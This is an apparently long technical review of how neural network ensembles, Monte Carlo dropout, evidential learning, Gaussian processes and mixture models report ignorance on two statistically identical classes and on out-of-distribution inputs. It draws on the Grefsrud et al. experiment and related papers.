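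D'Angelo and Henning conclude that building in knowledge that improves predictions can conflict with being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. One of their examples is a model that allows only two hypotheses, which disagree at every input. Data from a limited region can identify the true hypothesis, and then no uncertainty remains anywhere. They also fitted data with a known periodic pattern. A model that assumed periodicity had a lower average test error than one that did not (0.014 against 0.029), although the results varied considerably between runs. The periodic model did not become more uncertain far from the data, because periodicity implies that the pattern continues there.

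The same extrapolation can happen without anyone deciding that it is justified. A Gaussian process, which places a prior on whole functions and can tune that prior to the data, may learn that the function is constant and then report almost no uncertainty anywhere. The low spread then depends on an assumption in the model, and whether it is correct depends on whether the user has reason to accept that assumption.

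If the user is unsure, overstating ignorance is often the less harmful mistake. Suppose two models predict 100 labels from the unfamiliar region one at a time, updating after each. One starts from Beta(5000, 5000) and the other from the uniform distribution. If the labels are evenly split, the uniform start has a total cross-entropy loss about 2 nats higher (71.4 versus 69.3). If all the labels are the same, its loss is about 64 nats lower (4.6 versus 68.8). If these were the only two possibilities, the uniform start would have the lower expected loss whenever the chance of identical labels exceeded about 3%.

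### Decisions for which the spread matters

Another objection is that the spread should not affect decisions. Suppose an action has utility u₁ if the label is class 1 and u₂ if it is class 2. If the frequency of class 1 is ν, the expected utility is νu₁ + (1 − ν)u₂. This is linear in ν, so its average over any second-order distribution with mean m is mu₁ + (1 − m)u₂, which does not depend on the spread. The best action is therefore the same for two inputs with a mean of one half, even if one is familiar and the other is new.

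The derivation is correct for a single decision with fixed payoffs, made by someone who maximises expected payoff. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. By that definition, the two inputs are equally uncertain when the only task is to predict one label, so the fifth premise fails and the near-zero spread is harmless. But many practical decisions do not have this form.

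#### Asking for a label

Suppose the model may ask for one label before predicting another at the same input. Its best prediction is then that the second label will match the first. If the mean is one half, the probability of a match is

E[ν² + (1 − ν)²] = ½ + 2 × spread²

so one label raises the expected accuracy of the next prediction by twice the squared spread. This is 0.167 for the uniform distribution and 0.00005 for a spread of 0.005. If 100 future decisions depend on the same frequency, one label is worth about 17 extra correct answers in the first case and 0.005 in the second. A model that reports 0.005 when it should report 0.289 undervalues the label by a factor of more than 3,000.

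Active learning applies this idea to training. A model repeatedly selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, then retrains on them. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a pool of 1,000 ordinary images and 60,000 deliberately ambiguous ones. Training began with 20 labelled digits, and each round added five more. Selecting the images with the highest predictive entropy never raised test accuracy above about 50%. Their own method, which selects images in sparsely populated parts of the network's internal representation, reached 70% with 240 labels.

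The experiment deliberately used an extreme proportion of ambiguous images, and the two models differed in more than how they handled ambiguity. A cleaner comparison uses the same kind of ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, with two rules for choosing which images to label. On ordinary digits alone, ensembles needed 155 labels to reach 90% accuracy with mutual information and 185 with predictive entropy. With the ambiguous images added, mutual information again did better, and its advantage widened as the number of labels grew.

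Identical classes would be an even worse case for entropy. Every familiar input has the maximum entropy of ln 2, so a model that requests labels where entropy is highest would keep requesting random labels. If the spread were mistakenly low everywhere, a model that requests labels by spread would not favor the unfamiliar region, where labels would be informative.

#### Deferring to a person

A model can also hand an input to a person. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and consulting a person costs 0.1. For an input from two identical classes, a person with the same information is right half the time, so consulting them lowers the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. For an unfamiliar input, the person might recognise it and be right 90% of the time, which would raise the expected payoff to 0.8. A rule based only on the mean has to treat both inputs alike, so it either pays for a consultation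 that doesn't help with the first input or forgoes one that might help with the second.

This reply is weaker than the one about labels, because deferring to a person helps only if they know more than the model. A high spread shows that further knowledge could improve the answer, but it does not show whether anyone has that knowledge.

#### Decisions that share an error

The number of errors a model makes can be much harder to predict when its uncertainty comes from ignorance than when it comes from familiar ambiguity. Suppose a model answers "class 1" for 100 unfamiliar inputs, and the frequency of class 1 is the same for all of them. If that frequency is known to be one half, the number of correct answers will be close to 50, and the chance of fewer than 20 is about one in seven billion. If the frequency could equally be anything from 0 to 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to 100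 is equally likely, and the chance of fewer than 20 is about one in five. The expected number is 50 in both cases, so someone who could not tolerate more than 80 errors would need to know which case applied.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show that such dependence can also change which action has the highest expected payoff. A service recommends two films to a user and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. There are two equally common types of user, and the service does not know this user's type. The first type almost certainly enjoys film A and not film B, and the second type the reverse. Films C and D are safer choices. Each type enjoys one of them with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5, so the average probability of enjoying each film is about 0.62.

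C and D have the highest individual probabilities, and together they succeed about 87% of the time. A and B each have a probability of only one half, but together they succeed almost every time. If two independent coin tosses decided the user's reactions to A and B, that pair would succeed 75% of the time, and C and D would be the better choice. The best recommendation therefore depends on whether the probabilities for A and B reflect ambiguity or ignorance, and on how the unknown frequencies are related.

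*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that in some problems, a model whose predictions for individual inputs are as good as possible can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses. Wen and colleagues show that joint predictions, which assign probabilities to combinations of labels across several inputs, lead to good decisions if they are accurate enough. Reporting a spread for each input is a step towards joint prediction, but it does not show which predictions would be wrong together.

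The objection therefore holds for an isolated prediction when the model can't ask or defer. It also holds for many such predictions if they are independent or if only their average payoff counts. It fails when the model can gather information or get help, or when several outcomes matter jointly.

### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

D'Angelo and Henning question whether uncertainty outside the support should be called epistemic. It may never vanish, however much training data arrives, so it does not fit the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. In their account it cannot be aleatoric either, because aleatoric uncertainty exists only where the data source produces inputs. They still call it epistemic for lack of a better word.

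The usual reply is that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data someone can collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* includes this dependence in its definition by specifying a policy for acquiring data, along with a model and a loss.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* splits epistemic uncertainty along the same lines, and a noisy version of its two-input problem shows how much the choice of data can matter. Labels at the familiar input are still fair coin tosses, but at the unfamiliar one 90% of labels belong to one class, and nobody knows which. The mutual information at the unfamiliar input stays at 0.368 nats however many labels are collected from the familiar one, while ten labels from the unfamiliar input bring it below 0.007 nats on average.

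The distinction matters in practice even if the training data occasionally include the unfamiliar input. If one training example in a million came from that input, the average mutual information after 780,000 examples would still be at least 0.09 nats. If a model reports only "high epistemic uncertainty", its user can't tell whether to collect more data or different data, and the wrong choice could waste the whole budget.

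de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, draw a similar line. They list "out-of-distribution uncertainty" separately from the statistical uncertainty due to a finite sample, on the grounds that many networks can fit the training region equally well and still disagree elsewhere. They then use "epistemic uncertainty" for the two together.

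If labels exist outside the support and someone could obtain them, the objection is therefore mainly about terminology. A class frequency exists there but the data do not reveal it, and a wide spread over its possible values correctly describes this. But if the classes do not apply at all, there is no class frequency to be ignorant of. For example, no label can settle whether a picture of a shirt is a 3 or an 8. Even a uniform distribution over possible frequencies is misleading in this case, and the model should report that the classes do not apply.

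The spread therefore measures uncertainty about the class probability, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) warning indicates that the input is unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using uncertainty to detect OOD inputs wrongly equates being uncertain with being out of distribution, and that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not fix this. In the clinical trial, for example, a patient of an age never seen before is out of distribution, yet the probability of one half is known almost exactly. A model that had to flag such patients would need a separate check on the input, because the correct spread would be too narrow to identify them.

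## An experiment with two identical classes and six methods

For two identical classes, a method should report a constant mean with a spread that grows away from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues tested whether six methods do this, as an addition to a larger experiment on classes that only partly overlap. They generated all the data, so they could compare each estimate with the true class frequency.

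### The data

All the points lie on the plane described at the start, with a gamma-distributed distance r from the origin and a uniformly random direction. The larger experiment used two datasets. Dataset B is the pair of classes worked out earlier, both with shape 3, and with scales of 2 and 4. In dataset A, the first class has shape 5 and scale 2, for a mean distance of 10, and the second has shape 3 and scale 6, for a mean distance of 18. The second class is more common very near the origin and beyond about r = 14, and the first is more common in between.

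Grefsrud and colleagues trained every method on seven amounts of data, from 250 to 10,000 points, and tested it on 10,000 fresh points. They also made two sets of 130 OOD points, with each set placed at 26 distances along each of five evenly spaced directions. The distances run from 80 to 120 in the near set and from 700 to 1,000 in the far set.

For dataset A, the near set is only just outside the support. A training set of 10,000 points would have an average of 0.8 points beyond r = 80, and a better than even chance of having at least one.

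### The six methods

- A neural network ensemble takes the mean of its networks' outputs as the probability and their standard deviation as the spread.
- An ensemble with conflictual loss works the same way, but an extra term in the loss pushes half of the networks towards each class.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off a random selection of its weights on each of 500 passes. The probability and spread come from the 500 outputs.
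- Evidential deep learning trains one network to output the parameters of a Beta distribution.
- A Gaussian process starts from a prior over logit functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar logits, and updates it on the labels.
- A Dirichlet process mixture model describes the inputs and labels together as a sum of simple components, and derives the class probability from that description.

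The Gaussian process and the mixture model are nonparametric Bayesian methods, so their complexity can grow with the data. The other four methods use neural networks, which had three hidden layers of 200 units with ReLU activations in the main experiment. Grefsrud and colleagues trained each neural network method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest cross-entropy on 5,000 validation points.

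### Results for overlapping classes

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where data were plentiful, up to about r = 30 in dataset A and r = 20 in dataset B, and they improved with more training data. In the tails beyond those distances, the Gaussian process and the mixture model gave probabilities closer to one half than the true class frequency. This worsened their calibration scores there but barely changed their scores on the whole test set.

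At the OOD points, the ReLU networks became almost certain of one class. Dropout and the two kinds of ensemble had a spread of about zero there at every training size. Evidential learning did too, except on the near set for dataset A, where its spread grew with more training data. Only the Gaussian process and the mixture model had a higher spread far from the data than near it.

It is debatable whether the networks' probabilities were wrong. At r = 80, the class with the longer tail accounts for all but about one in 100 million points in dataset A, and all but one in 60 million in dataset B. Near-certainty is therefore correct for a point from the same source as the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues wanted a probability of one half, because a point so far out is unlikely to come from that source. Identical classes avoid this disagreement, since the extrapolated class frequency and the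 uninformed answer are both one half.

They also make the spread easier to interpret. For all six methods, the spread was roughly proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the estimated probability. This factor is largest when q is one half and zero when q is 0 or 1, so on datasets A and B a tiny spread tends to accompany an extreme probability. But if a method correctly reports one half, a tiny spread needs another explanation, because the factor is then at its largest.

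#### How the spread changed with more data

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proposed conflictual loss because the ignorance measured by existing methods did not always fall as data accumulated. The paper proves that if a model is updated exactly by Bayes' rule, new labels cannot raise mutual information on average, although a particular label can.

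In Grefsrud and colleagues' experiment, the average spread on ordinary test points fell or stayed level for five of the six methods. It rose for the sixth, evidential learning, so that method's output is hard to interpret as an amount of evidence.

The Gaussian process's spread at the OOD points fell as the training set grew, but this is not necessarily an improvement, because almost all the added points were near the centre. Its software tunes a setting called the output variance, which controls how widely the logit can vary, and on dataset A the tuned value fell from 1.97 with 250 points to 1.09 with 10,000. The mixture model's spread at the OOD points fell with more data on dataset B but rose on dataset A. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that numerical error caused the rise, because the model has to divide extremely small densities.

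#### Other settings and activation functions

The neural network results could have come from a poor choice of settings, so Grefsrud and colleagues tried many others. They varied the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the size of the network, from one hidden layer of 20 units to eight layers of 2,000. They also varied settings specific to each method, such as the share of weights that dropout switches off.

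Some combinations did give a high spread at the OOD points. Those combinations tended to be less accurate and less well calibrated on ordinary data, and the high spreads were too sporadic to serve as a warning. For evidential learning, the spread was usually close to zero even when the network had trained badly.

Replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, changed how the networks extrapolated. On dataset B, the probabilities from both kinds of ensemble still did not return to one half. Their spreads on the near set remained much lower than those of the Gaussian process and the mixture model. Evidential learning became very unpredictable on that dataset. The main conclusion about neural networks therefore depends partly on the activation function, but neither function tested gave the desired behaviour.

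### Results for identical classes

In the identical-class test, both classes had shape 5 and scale 2. The mean distance from the origin is 10, and the farthest of 2,000 training points would typically be a little over 30 away. The chance that a given training point lies beyond r = 80 is about 5 in 10¹³, so neither OOD set has training data near it.

The paper is inconsistent about these parameters. Its first version assigns them to class 2 in dataset A, but the parameter list in the revised version gives class 2 a shape of 3 and a scale of 6. The labels in the list are probably swapped, because the reported probability of class 1 in dataset A approaches 1 far from the data, as it should if class 1 has the longer tail. If the list is right, about two in 10,000 training points would lie beyond r = 80, but the far set would still be entirely outside the support.

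The correct function is much simpler here than for datasets A and B. A network represents it exactly if all the weights and offsets in its last layer are zero, which makes the logit 0 at every input. A wrong answer therefore cannot be due to a lack of flexibility in the network.

| Method | Probability of class 1 at OOD points | Spread at OOD points |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Varied with settings and direction | Not reliably high |
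| Ensemble with conflictual loss | Varied with settings and direction | Not reliably high |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Varied with settings and direction | Not reliably high |
| Evidential learning, weak regulariser | 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| Dirichlet process mixture model | About 0.5 | About 0.29 |
| Target under a uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.289 |

#### Ensembles and dropout

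Dropout and the two kinds of ensemble did not even get the mean right. Their probabilities at the OOD points varied greatly between combinations of settings. They also varied with the direction from the origin, which should make no difference.

Averaging over directions could hide this error. A method that gave 0.95 in half of the directions and 0.05 in the other half would average 0.5, even though every estimate would be badly wrong. Maps of the estimates for dataset A suggest where such patterns come from. The ReLU ensembles divided the plane along straight lines, and dropout blurred those lines but kept the same underlying division.

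Identical classes also make it harder to choose good settings. On datasets A and B, a user could discard a badly trained network because of its low accuracy, but accuracy can't identify such a network when the classes are identical. Cross-entropy on validation data doesn't measure the outputs at r = 700.

#### Evidential learning

Evidential learning was the only neural network method that gave one half at the OOD points. It did so when its regulariser, a term in the loss that penalises evidence for the wrong class, had a small enough weight. Even then, its spread was close to zero.

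This is the failure described in the previous section. Even a spread of 0.01 around one half would correspond to about 2,500 labels at that input under a uniform prior, but there were none. The evidential network could have represented this lack of labels by outputting zero evidence for both classes, which gives the uniform distribution Beta(1, 1).

#### The Gaussian process

The Gaussian process's predictions also stayed close to one half, but their spread approached zero everywhere as the training set grew. This is correct near the data, but far from the data it depends on the assumption that the class frequency is constant, which nothing in the experiment justified. Tuning quickly drove the output variance towards zero, which amounts to inferring that the logit hardly varies.

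On datasets A and B, the same method was one of the two whose spread rose away from the data. On identical classes, its mean and spread are almost the same inside and outside the support, so neither could be used to detect an OOD input. A user who had tested the method only on partly overlapping classes would have had no reason to expect this.

#### The mixture model

Only the Dirichlet process mixture model gave the desired answer at the OOD points, which was a probability of about one half with a spread close to 0.5/√3. Within the support, its estimates were noisy but fluctuated around one half.

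0.5/√3, or 0.289, comes from the model's default Beta(1, 1) prior for the class frequency. The close match shows that the model returned to that prior far from the data, where the training labels had little influence.

It is unclear whether the result would hold with a larger training set. Identical classes made both the Gaussian process and the mixture model computationally difficult, and Grefsrud and colleagues could evaluate them on no more than 2,000 points. This limit matters little for the Gaussian process, because its spread had already collapsed, but it matters more for the mixture model, whose OOD spread changed with the amount of data on the other two datasets, rising on one and falling on the other.

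### How much weight the test can bear

Grefsrud and colleagues describe the identical-class test only briefly and plot results for just two methods, the ordinary ensemble and evidential learning. The size of the spread is therefore less certain for conflictual loss and dropout than for the methods whose values they plot or state. They also tested only one two-dimensional distribution, so the results do not show how often the same failures occur with images or other inputs with many features.

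The failures are still informative, because a method that reports near-certainty that the class probability is one half on such simple data cannot be relied on to report ignorance whenever data are missing. The mixture model's success is harder to generalise, because the model has to fit the distribution of the inputs as well as the labels, which becomes much more difficult as the number of features grows.

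Grefsrud and colleagues submitted the first version of the paper on 15 August 2025, with the identical-class test in an appendix. The revised version moves the test into the main results and adds experiments with tanh. Its main finding about neural networks far from the data now covers only those with ReLU activations, whereas the original abstract referred to deep learning methods in general. Both versions report that evidence of missing data did not reliably increase the networks' spread.

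The identical-class test appears to have no published replication. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports the closest related experiment, which compares dropout with Gaussian processes and with Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The task was to predict a number from one input, using 15, 50 or 150 training points with a gap in the middle of their range. Dropout's uncertainty estimates proved unreliable, which supports the doubts about dropout where data are missing. However, the task had no classes, so it could not test whether dropout confuses missing data with two indistinguishable classes.

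## Ignorance measured by disagreement between trained networks

Ensembles and dropout both gave erratic out-of-distribution probabilities on identical classes. Both methods estimate ignorance by comparing the outputs of several networks, which works only if networks that fit the data disagree where there are no data. They may not disagree there when the classes are identical.

### Deep ensembles

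Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the following procedure for networks with the same architecture:

1. Give each network its own random starting weights. The recommended number of networks is five.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
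3. At a new input, average the networks' probabilities.
4. Measure disagreement by the KL divergence of each network's output from the average. The mean of these divergences is the mutual information defined earlier.

Bagging also makes networks differ, by training each one on a random resample of the data. A resample of the original size leaves out about 37% of the points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made performance worse.

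In one experiment, ensembles trained on handwritten digits were tested on images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose as networks were added, and it rose faster than for dropout, which stayed very confident about some letters. Entropy was a fair measure of ignorance there because digit classes, unlike statistically identical ones, rarely overlap.

### Monte Carlo dropout

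Dropout sets a random selection of hidden units to zero at each training step, which reduces overfitting. It is normally off when the network makes predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and treat the variance between repeated passes on the same input as a measure of uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no extra training for this.

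Gal and Ghahramani derive dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more natural to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, at least when the user fixes the dropout rate in advance, because a Bayesian belief has to depend on the data and a fixed rate does not.

### The shared assumption

Both methods assume that fitted networks agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. Ideally, as de Mathelin and colleagues describe it, ignorance at an input is the variety of outputs among all the functions that fit the training data acceptably. These functions must all agree inside the support of the data, but the few that training finds may also agree outside it.

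Disagreement is also a poor measure of how many labels the networks were trained on. For any given output, the average loss is the same whether 7 of 10 labels are class 1 or 700 of 1,000 are, so minimising it leads to the same result. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the number of training points matters only through weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should be inversely proportional to that number.

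Bagging makes disagreement partly reflect the number of labels. Resampling the 10 labels gives the share of class 1 a standard deviation of 0.145, and resampling the 1,000 gives 0.0145, close to the Beta spreads of 0.13 and 0.014. But resampling a single label always returns that label, so the spread is zero, and where there are no labels there is nothing to resample.

### Slopes fitted to noise

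A ReLU network divides the plane into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight path outwards from the origin eventually stays in one region. From there, the logit at distance r from the origin is c + sr, where c is a constant and s is the slope in that direction. Unless s is zero, the probability tends to 0 or 1 as r grows.

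Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network being an exception to this result unless its output was constant. For identical classes, however, a constant output is the ideal fit, so training pushes the slope towards zero, and any slope that remains is noise.

We can calculate the size of that noise for a classifier with a linear logit. If both classes have shape 5 and scale 2, as in the identical-class experiment, the mean square of each coordinate is 60. Each training point then contributes ¼ × 60 = 15 units of information about the slope, so the slope's standard error with N points is 1/√(15N). That is 0.01 for about 670 points and 0.006 for 2,000.

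A slope of 0.01 does almost no harm inside the support. It gives a probability of at most 0.525 at r = 10 and raises the average loss by 0.00075 nats. With 5,000 validation points, the sampling error in that difference is about 0.00055 nats, so validation would barely detect the slope. But at r = 1,000, the logit is 10 and the probability is 0.99995.

The table shows what an ensemble of ten networks would report in one direction, assuming that c is zero.

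| Slopes of the ten networks | Mean, r = 100 | Spread, r = 100 | Mean, r = 1,000 | Spread, r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.01, five at −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All at 0.01 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.99995 | 0 |
| Five at 0.00001, five at −0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |

Far from the data, networks with opposite slopes disagree, and their disagreement correctly indicates ignorance. If the slopes are the same, the networks agree on a wrong, extreme probability. If the slopes are close to zero, they agree on a probability of one half, with almost no spread. All three ensembles fit the training data about equally well.

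#### What decides whether the slopes differ

The straight-line classifier's loss has a single minimum, so every run on the same data reaches the same slope, whatever the starting weights. The noise comes from the labels, which all the networks share.

Bagging would make the slopes differ by only about their standard error. With ten million training points, the spread at r = 1,000 would fall to about 0.02, even though almost all the added points would lie near the centre.

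Networks with hidden layers can reach different solutions, and how much they differ far from the data depends partly on where their units switch on. Each first-layer unit is zero on one side of a line and rises linearly on the other. If a unit's weights and offset start in the same range, the default in some software, the line lies entirely beyond r = 80 for only about one unit in 24,000 before training. Most of the bends therefore start among the data, and the outer linear pieces extend back into the region the data occupy, where the shared labels constrain their slopes.

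If the offsets started in a range 100 times wider, the line would lie beyond r = 80 for about 39% of units. A unit that is zero at every training point gets no correction from the data, so only weight decay changes its random starting weights. It can therefore give each network a different slope far away. If weight decay halves the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, its slope falls to a quarter. The reported ignorance can thus change a great deal with the initialisation and regularisation, even for the same data.

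de Mathelin and colleagues make a similar diagnosis. They argue that weight decay and small starting weights confine training to functions with small weights, although functions with larger weights can fit the data just as well. On a standard toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, their ensemble and dropout networks all divided the plane roughly in two, and reported no uncertainty in large areas without data. Grefsrud and colleagues found that weight decay made little difference on their data, while the learning rate mattered much more. In their main settings, weight decay would shrink an otherwise untouched weight by less than 2% over a full training run.

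#### Why dropout tends towards zero spread

Dropout adds a pressure towards agreement. Suppose it acts on the last hidden layer with rate p, and unit j contributes aⱼ to the logit. With the usual rescaling of the units that remain, the variance of the logit between passes is

p/(1 − p) × (sum of aⱼ²)

When the classes are identical, a small logit t raises the expected loss by about t²/8 nats compared with a logit of zero. Without dropout, two units can contribute 1 and −1 without raising the loss, because they cancel. With a dropout rate of 0.3, one of them is sometimes missing, which raises the average loss by about 0.1 nats. Training with dropout therefore pushes each contribution towards zero, as well as their sum.

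If the last layer's weights reach zero, every pass gives the same output at every input. The best possible fit to identical classes is then a probability of one half with no spread, even at r = 1,000. In practice, noise keeps the weights from reaching exactly zero, which makes the erratic probabilities in the experiment possible.

### Images do not extend to infinity

Pixel values have limits, so no photograph corresponds to r = 1,000. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that diagrams of linear extrapolation in two dimensions are misleading for deep image networks. Such networks learn to detect features that separate their training classes. Unfamiliar images often lack those features, so they tend to produce smaller activations in the last hidden layer. In the paper's plotted examples from a network trained on three classes of digit,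 the activation vectors had lengths of 8 to 10 for digits and 1.3 to 3.9 for pictures of clothing.

Smaller activations bring the logits closer together and make the output less certain. This helps explain why ordinary softmax confidence achieves areas under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.99 on standard out-of-distribution tests, and why methods designed to measure ignorance typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

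The same effect could be unhelpful when the classes are identical. As the activations shrink, each network's logit approaches its final offset, which is close to zero if the classes are equally common. The networks would then avoid wrongly extreme probabilities, but they would agree on a probability of one half with almost no spread. Pearce and colleagues deliberately used datasets with little ambiguity, so their results do not test this case.

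### Less ignorance in larger networks

Even on ordinary datasets, disagreement does not always change as ignorance should. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with dropout, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the number of training images and the size of the networks. They expected mutual information on test images to fall with more data and rise with network size, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

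"The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole" reports that disagreement between networks trained on MNIST did fall with more data, but also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, where a peak was expected. The paper calls this the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Accuracy did not drop in the larger networks, so it did not reveal the problem.

The hole also affected OOD detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the area under the ROC curve fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. In those cases the networks tended to disagree less about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

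Fellaji and colleagues ran a broader version with a third dataset, SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the largest had 2,048 and 1,024. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones. The table gives the percentage of steps between neighbouring settings in which average mutual information moved in the expected direction, for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in that order.

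| Expected change | Ensemble | Dropout | Conflictual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower with more data | 100, 88, 42 | 100, 92, 77 | 100, 97, 98 |
| Lower with a smaller network | 0, 17, 15 | 0, 0, 12 | 96, 98, 100 |

The theory behind these expectations is weaker for neural networks than for simple models. Fellaji and colleagues show that in a Bayesian linear regression with uncorrelated features, the average ignorance is proportional to the number of parameters and falls as data accumulate, but they have no equivalent formula for deep networks. Their theorem about more data averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. Real labels can be improbable under that distribution, so a rise in mutual information does not prove their conclusion that the approximation to Bayesian inference was poor.

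#### A possible explanation

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. If we compare several ensembles only by their averaged predictions, the disagreement between them vanishes as each ensemble grows, because the averages approach the same value even though the networks inside each ensemble still differ. Kirsch showed this by dividing 24 image networks into groups of different sizes. Out-of-distribution detection slowly worsened as the groups grew.

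The evidence that this happens inside a single network is less direct. On MNIST, wider networks disagreed less but were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing. Detection depends only on whether unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones, so it doesn't have to get worse when disagreement falls overall. A falling score is a bigger problem for anyone who reads it as an amount of ignorance, because the same data then appear to support different degrees of certainty depending on the network's width.

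Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all starting weights are supposed to lead to the same function, but calls the connection speculative. That holds if the networks' initial outputs are zero. If the initial outputs are random and the loss is squared error, infinitely wide networks can still differ away from the data.

### Biasing networks towards different classes

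Conflictual loss tries to create disagreement deliberately, by pushing equal numbers of networks towards each class. A network that favours class c minimises the average over the training points of

−ln(probability of the correct label) − λ ln(probability of class c)

Fellaji and colleagues set λ to 0.05, which is like adding one invented label of class c for every 20 real ones.

For two identical classes, the best output for a network that favours class 1 is

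(½ + λ) / (1 + λ) = 0.524

and the other networks should output 0.476. The spread is therefore 0.024, the same as for a Beta distribution after about 440 evenly split labels. It stays there however many real labels arrive, because the invented ones increase in proportion.

The bias applies only at training points, so these slight preferences need not produce the strong disagreement that Fellaji and colleagues expect where data are absent. A network that outputs 0.524 everywhere minimises its loss exactly, so the spread can be 0.024 both inside and outside the support. If the networks also share a slope of 0.01, their logits at r = 1,000 are about 10.1 and 9.9, and the spread is only 0.000004. The bias can affect outputs on OOD inputs through the way a network generalises, but the loss does not control that effect.

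Applying the bias to OOD examples would have a much more direct effect. With no real labels to counteract it, each network would move towards certainty in its own class. The networks' average output would stay at 0.5, and the spread would approach 0.5. This would distinguish identical classes from missing data, which training towards uniform outputs cannot do. The result would still depend on the choice of examples, and de Mathelin and colleagues warn that methods which encourage disagreement on artificial OOD data may not generalise to other kinds of OOD data.

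The published results also show that more disagreement does not guarantee better detection. Averaged over all network and dataset sizes, conflictual loss raised mutual information on MNIST from an ordinary ensemble's 0.014 to 0.245, but lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.883 to 0.862. On CIFAR-10, it raised both mutual information, from 0.102 to 0.507, and the area under the curve, from 0.691 to 0.742.

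#### Spreading out the weights

de Mathelin and colleagues take another approach, which they call maximum weight entropy. They train a distribution over weights to keep the average training loss low while making the distribution as broad as possible. Weights that hardly affect the output on training data can then vary widely. A unit that is silent throughout the support but active outside it could therefore produce disagreement exactly where data are missing, even if the classes are identical.

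In their benchmark of more than 30 OOD detection methods, this approach was among the best three in every configuration. On the crescent-shaped classes, its uncertainty rose quickly outside the data, but differently when they limited how fast the function could change. The data were the same in both cases, so the size of the disagreement still depended on an assumption about how functions behave outside the support.

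### Rescaling disagreement after training

*JUCAL* leaves the trained networks alone and adjusts their logits with two constants. For two classes, let t̄ be the average logit and dₘ the difference between network m's logit and that average. The adjusted logit is

(t̄ + c₂dₘ) / c₁

A larger c₁ moves every network's prediction towards one half, while a larger c₂ increases the disagreement between them. The method sets both constants to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. On text classification tasks, it reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods.

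This can help when disagreement rises in the right places but by too little. *JUCAL* gives an example in which the networks differ slightly more where data are scarce, and a large c₂ turns that small difference into a useful warning. But if all the networks agree, every dₘ is zero and c₂ has no effect. If they agree on a logit of 10 at r = 1,000, setting c₁ to 100 would lower the probability to 0.525, but the spread would still be zero. The adjustment would only replace a wrong extreme probability with near-certainty that the probability is about one half.

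Identical classes create a further difficulty even when the networks disagree. Suppose that half the networks have a logit of 0.1 and half have −0.1 at every held-out input. Their average probability is one half whatever the constants are, so the cross-entropy is always ln 2. The spread, however, is 0.025 when both constants are 1 and 0.49 when c₂ is raised to 50. Both settings fit the held-out labels equally well, so choosing between them requires labels collected elsewhere or a prior belief about how much the class frequency can vary.

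## Ignorance measured against a prior belief

A Bayesian classifier starts from a prior over functions, each of which assigns a probability of class 1 to every input. To get the posterior, it multiplies each function's prior plausibility by the probability that function gives the observed labels, then rescales the results. The classifier's prediction at a new input is the average of the functions' outputs, weighted by the posterior, and the spread is the standard deviation of those outputs under the same weights.

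Two functions that agree at every training input give the training labels the same probability. If one is twice as plausible as the other under the prior, it is still twice as plausible under the posterior. Training therefore doesn't resolve any disagreement between them far from the data, and the model's ignorance there comes from the prior.

### A straight-line logit with a fixed prior

In Bayesian logistic regression, the logit is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, and each weight has a normal prior with mean 0. Grefsrud and colleagues did not test this model, but we can calculate its output after training on 10,000 points from their identical-class data.

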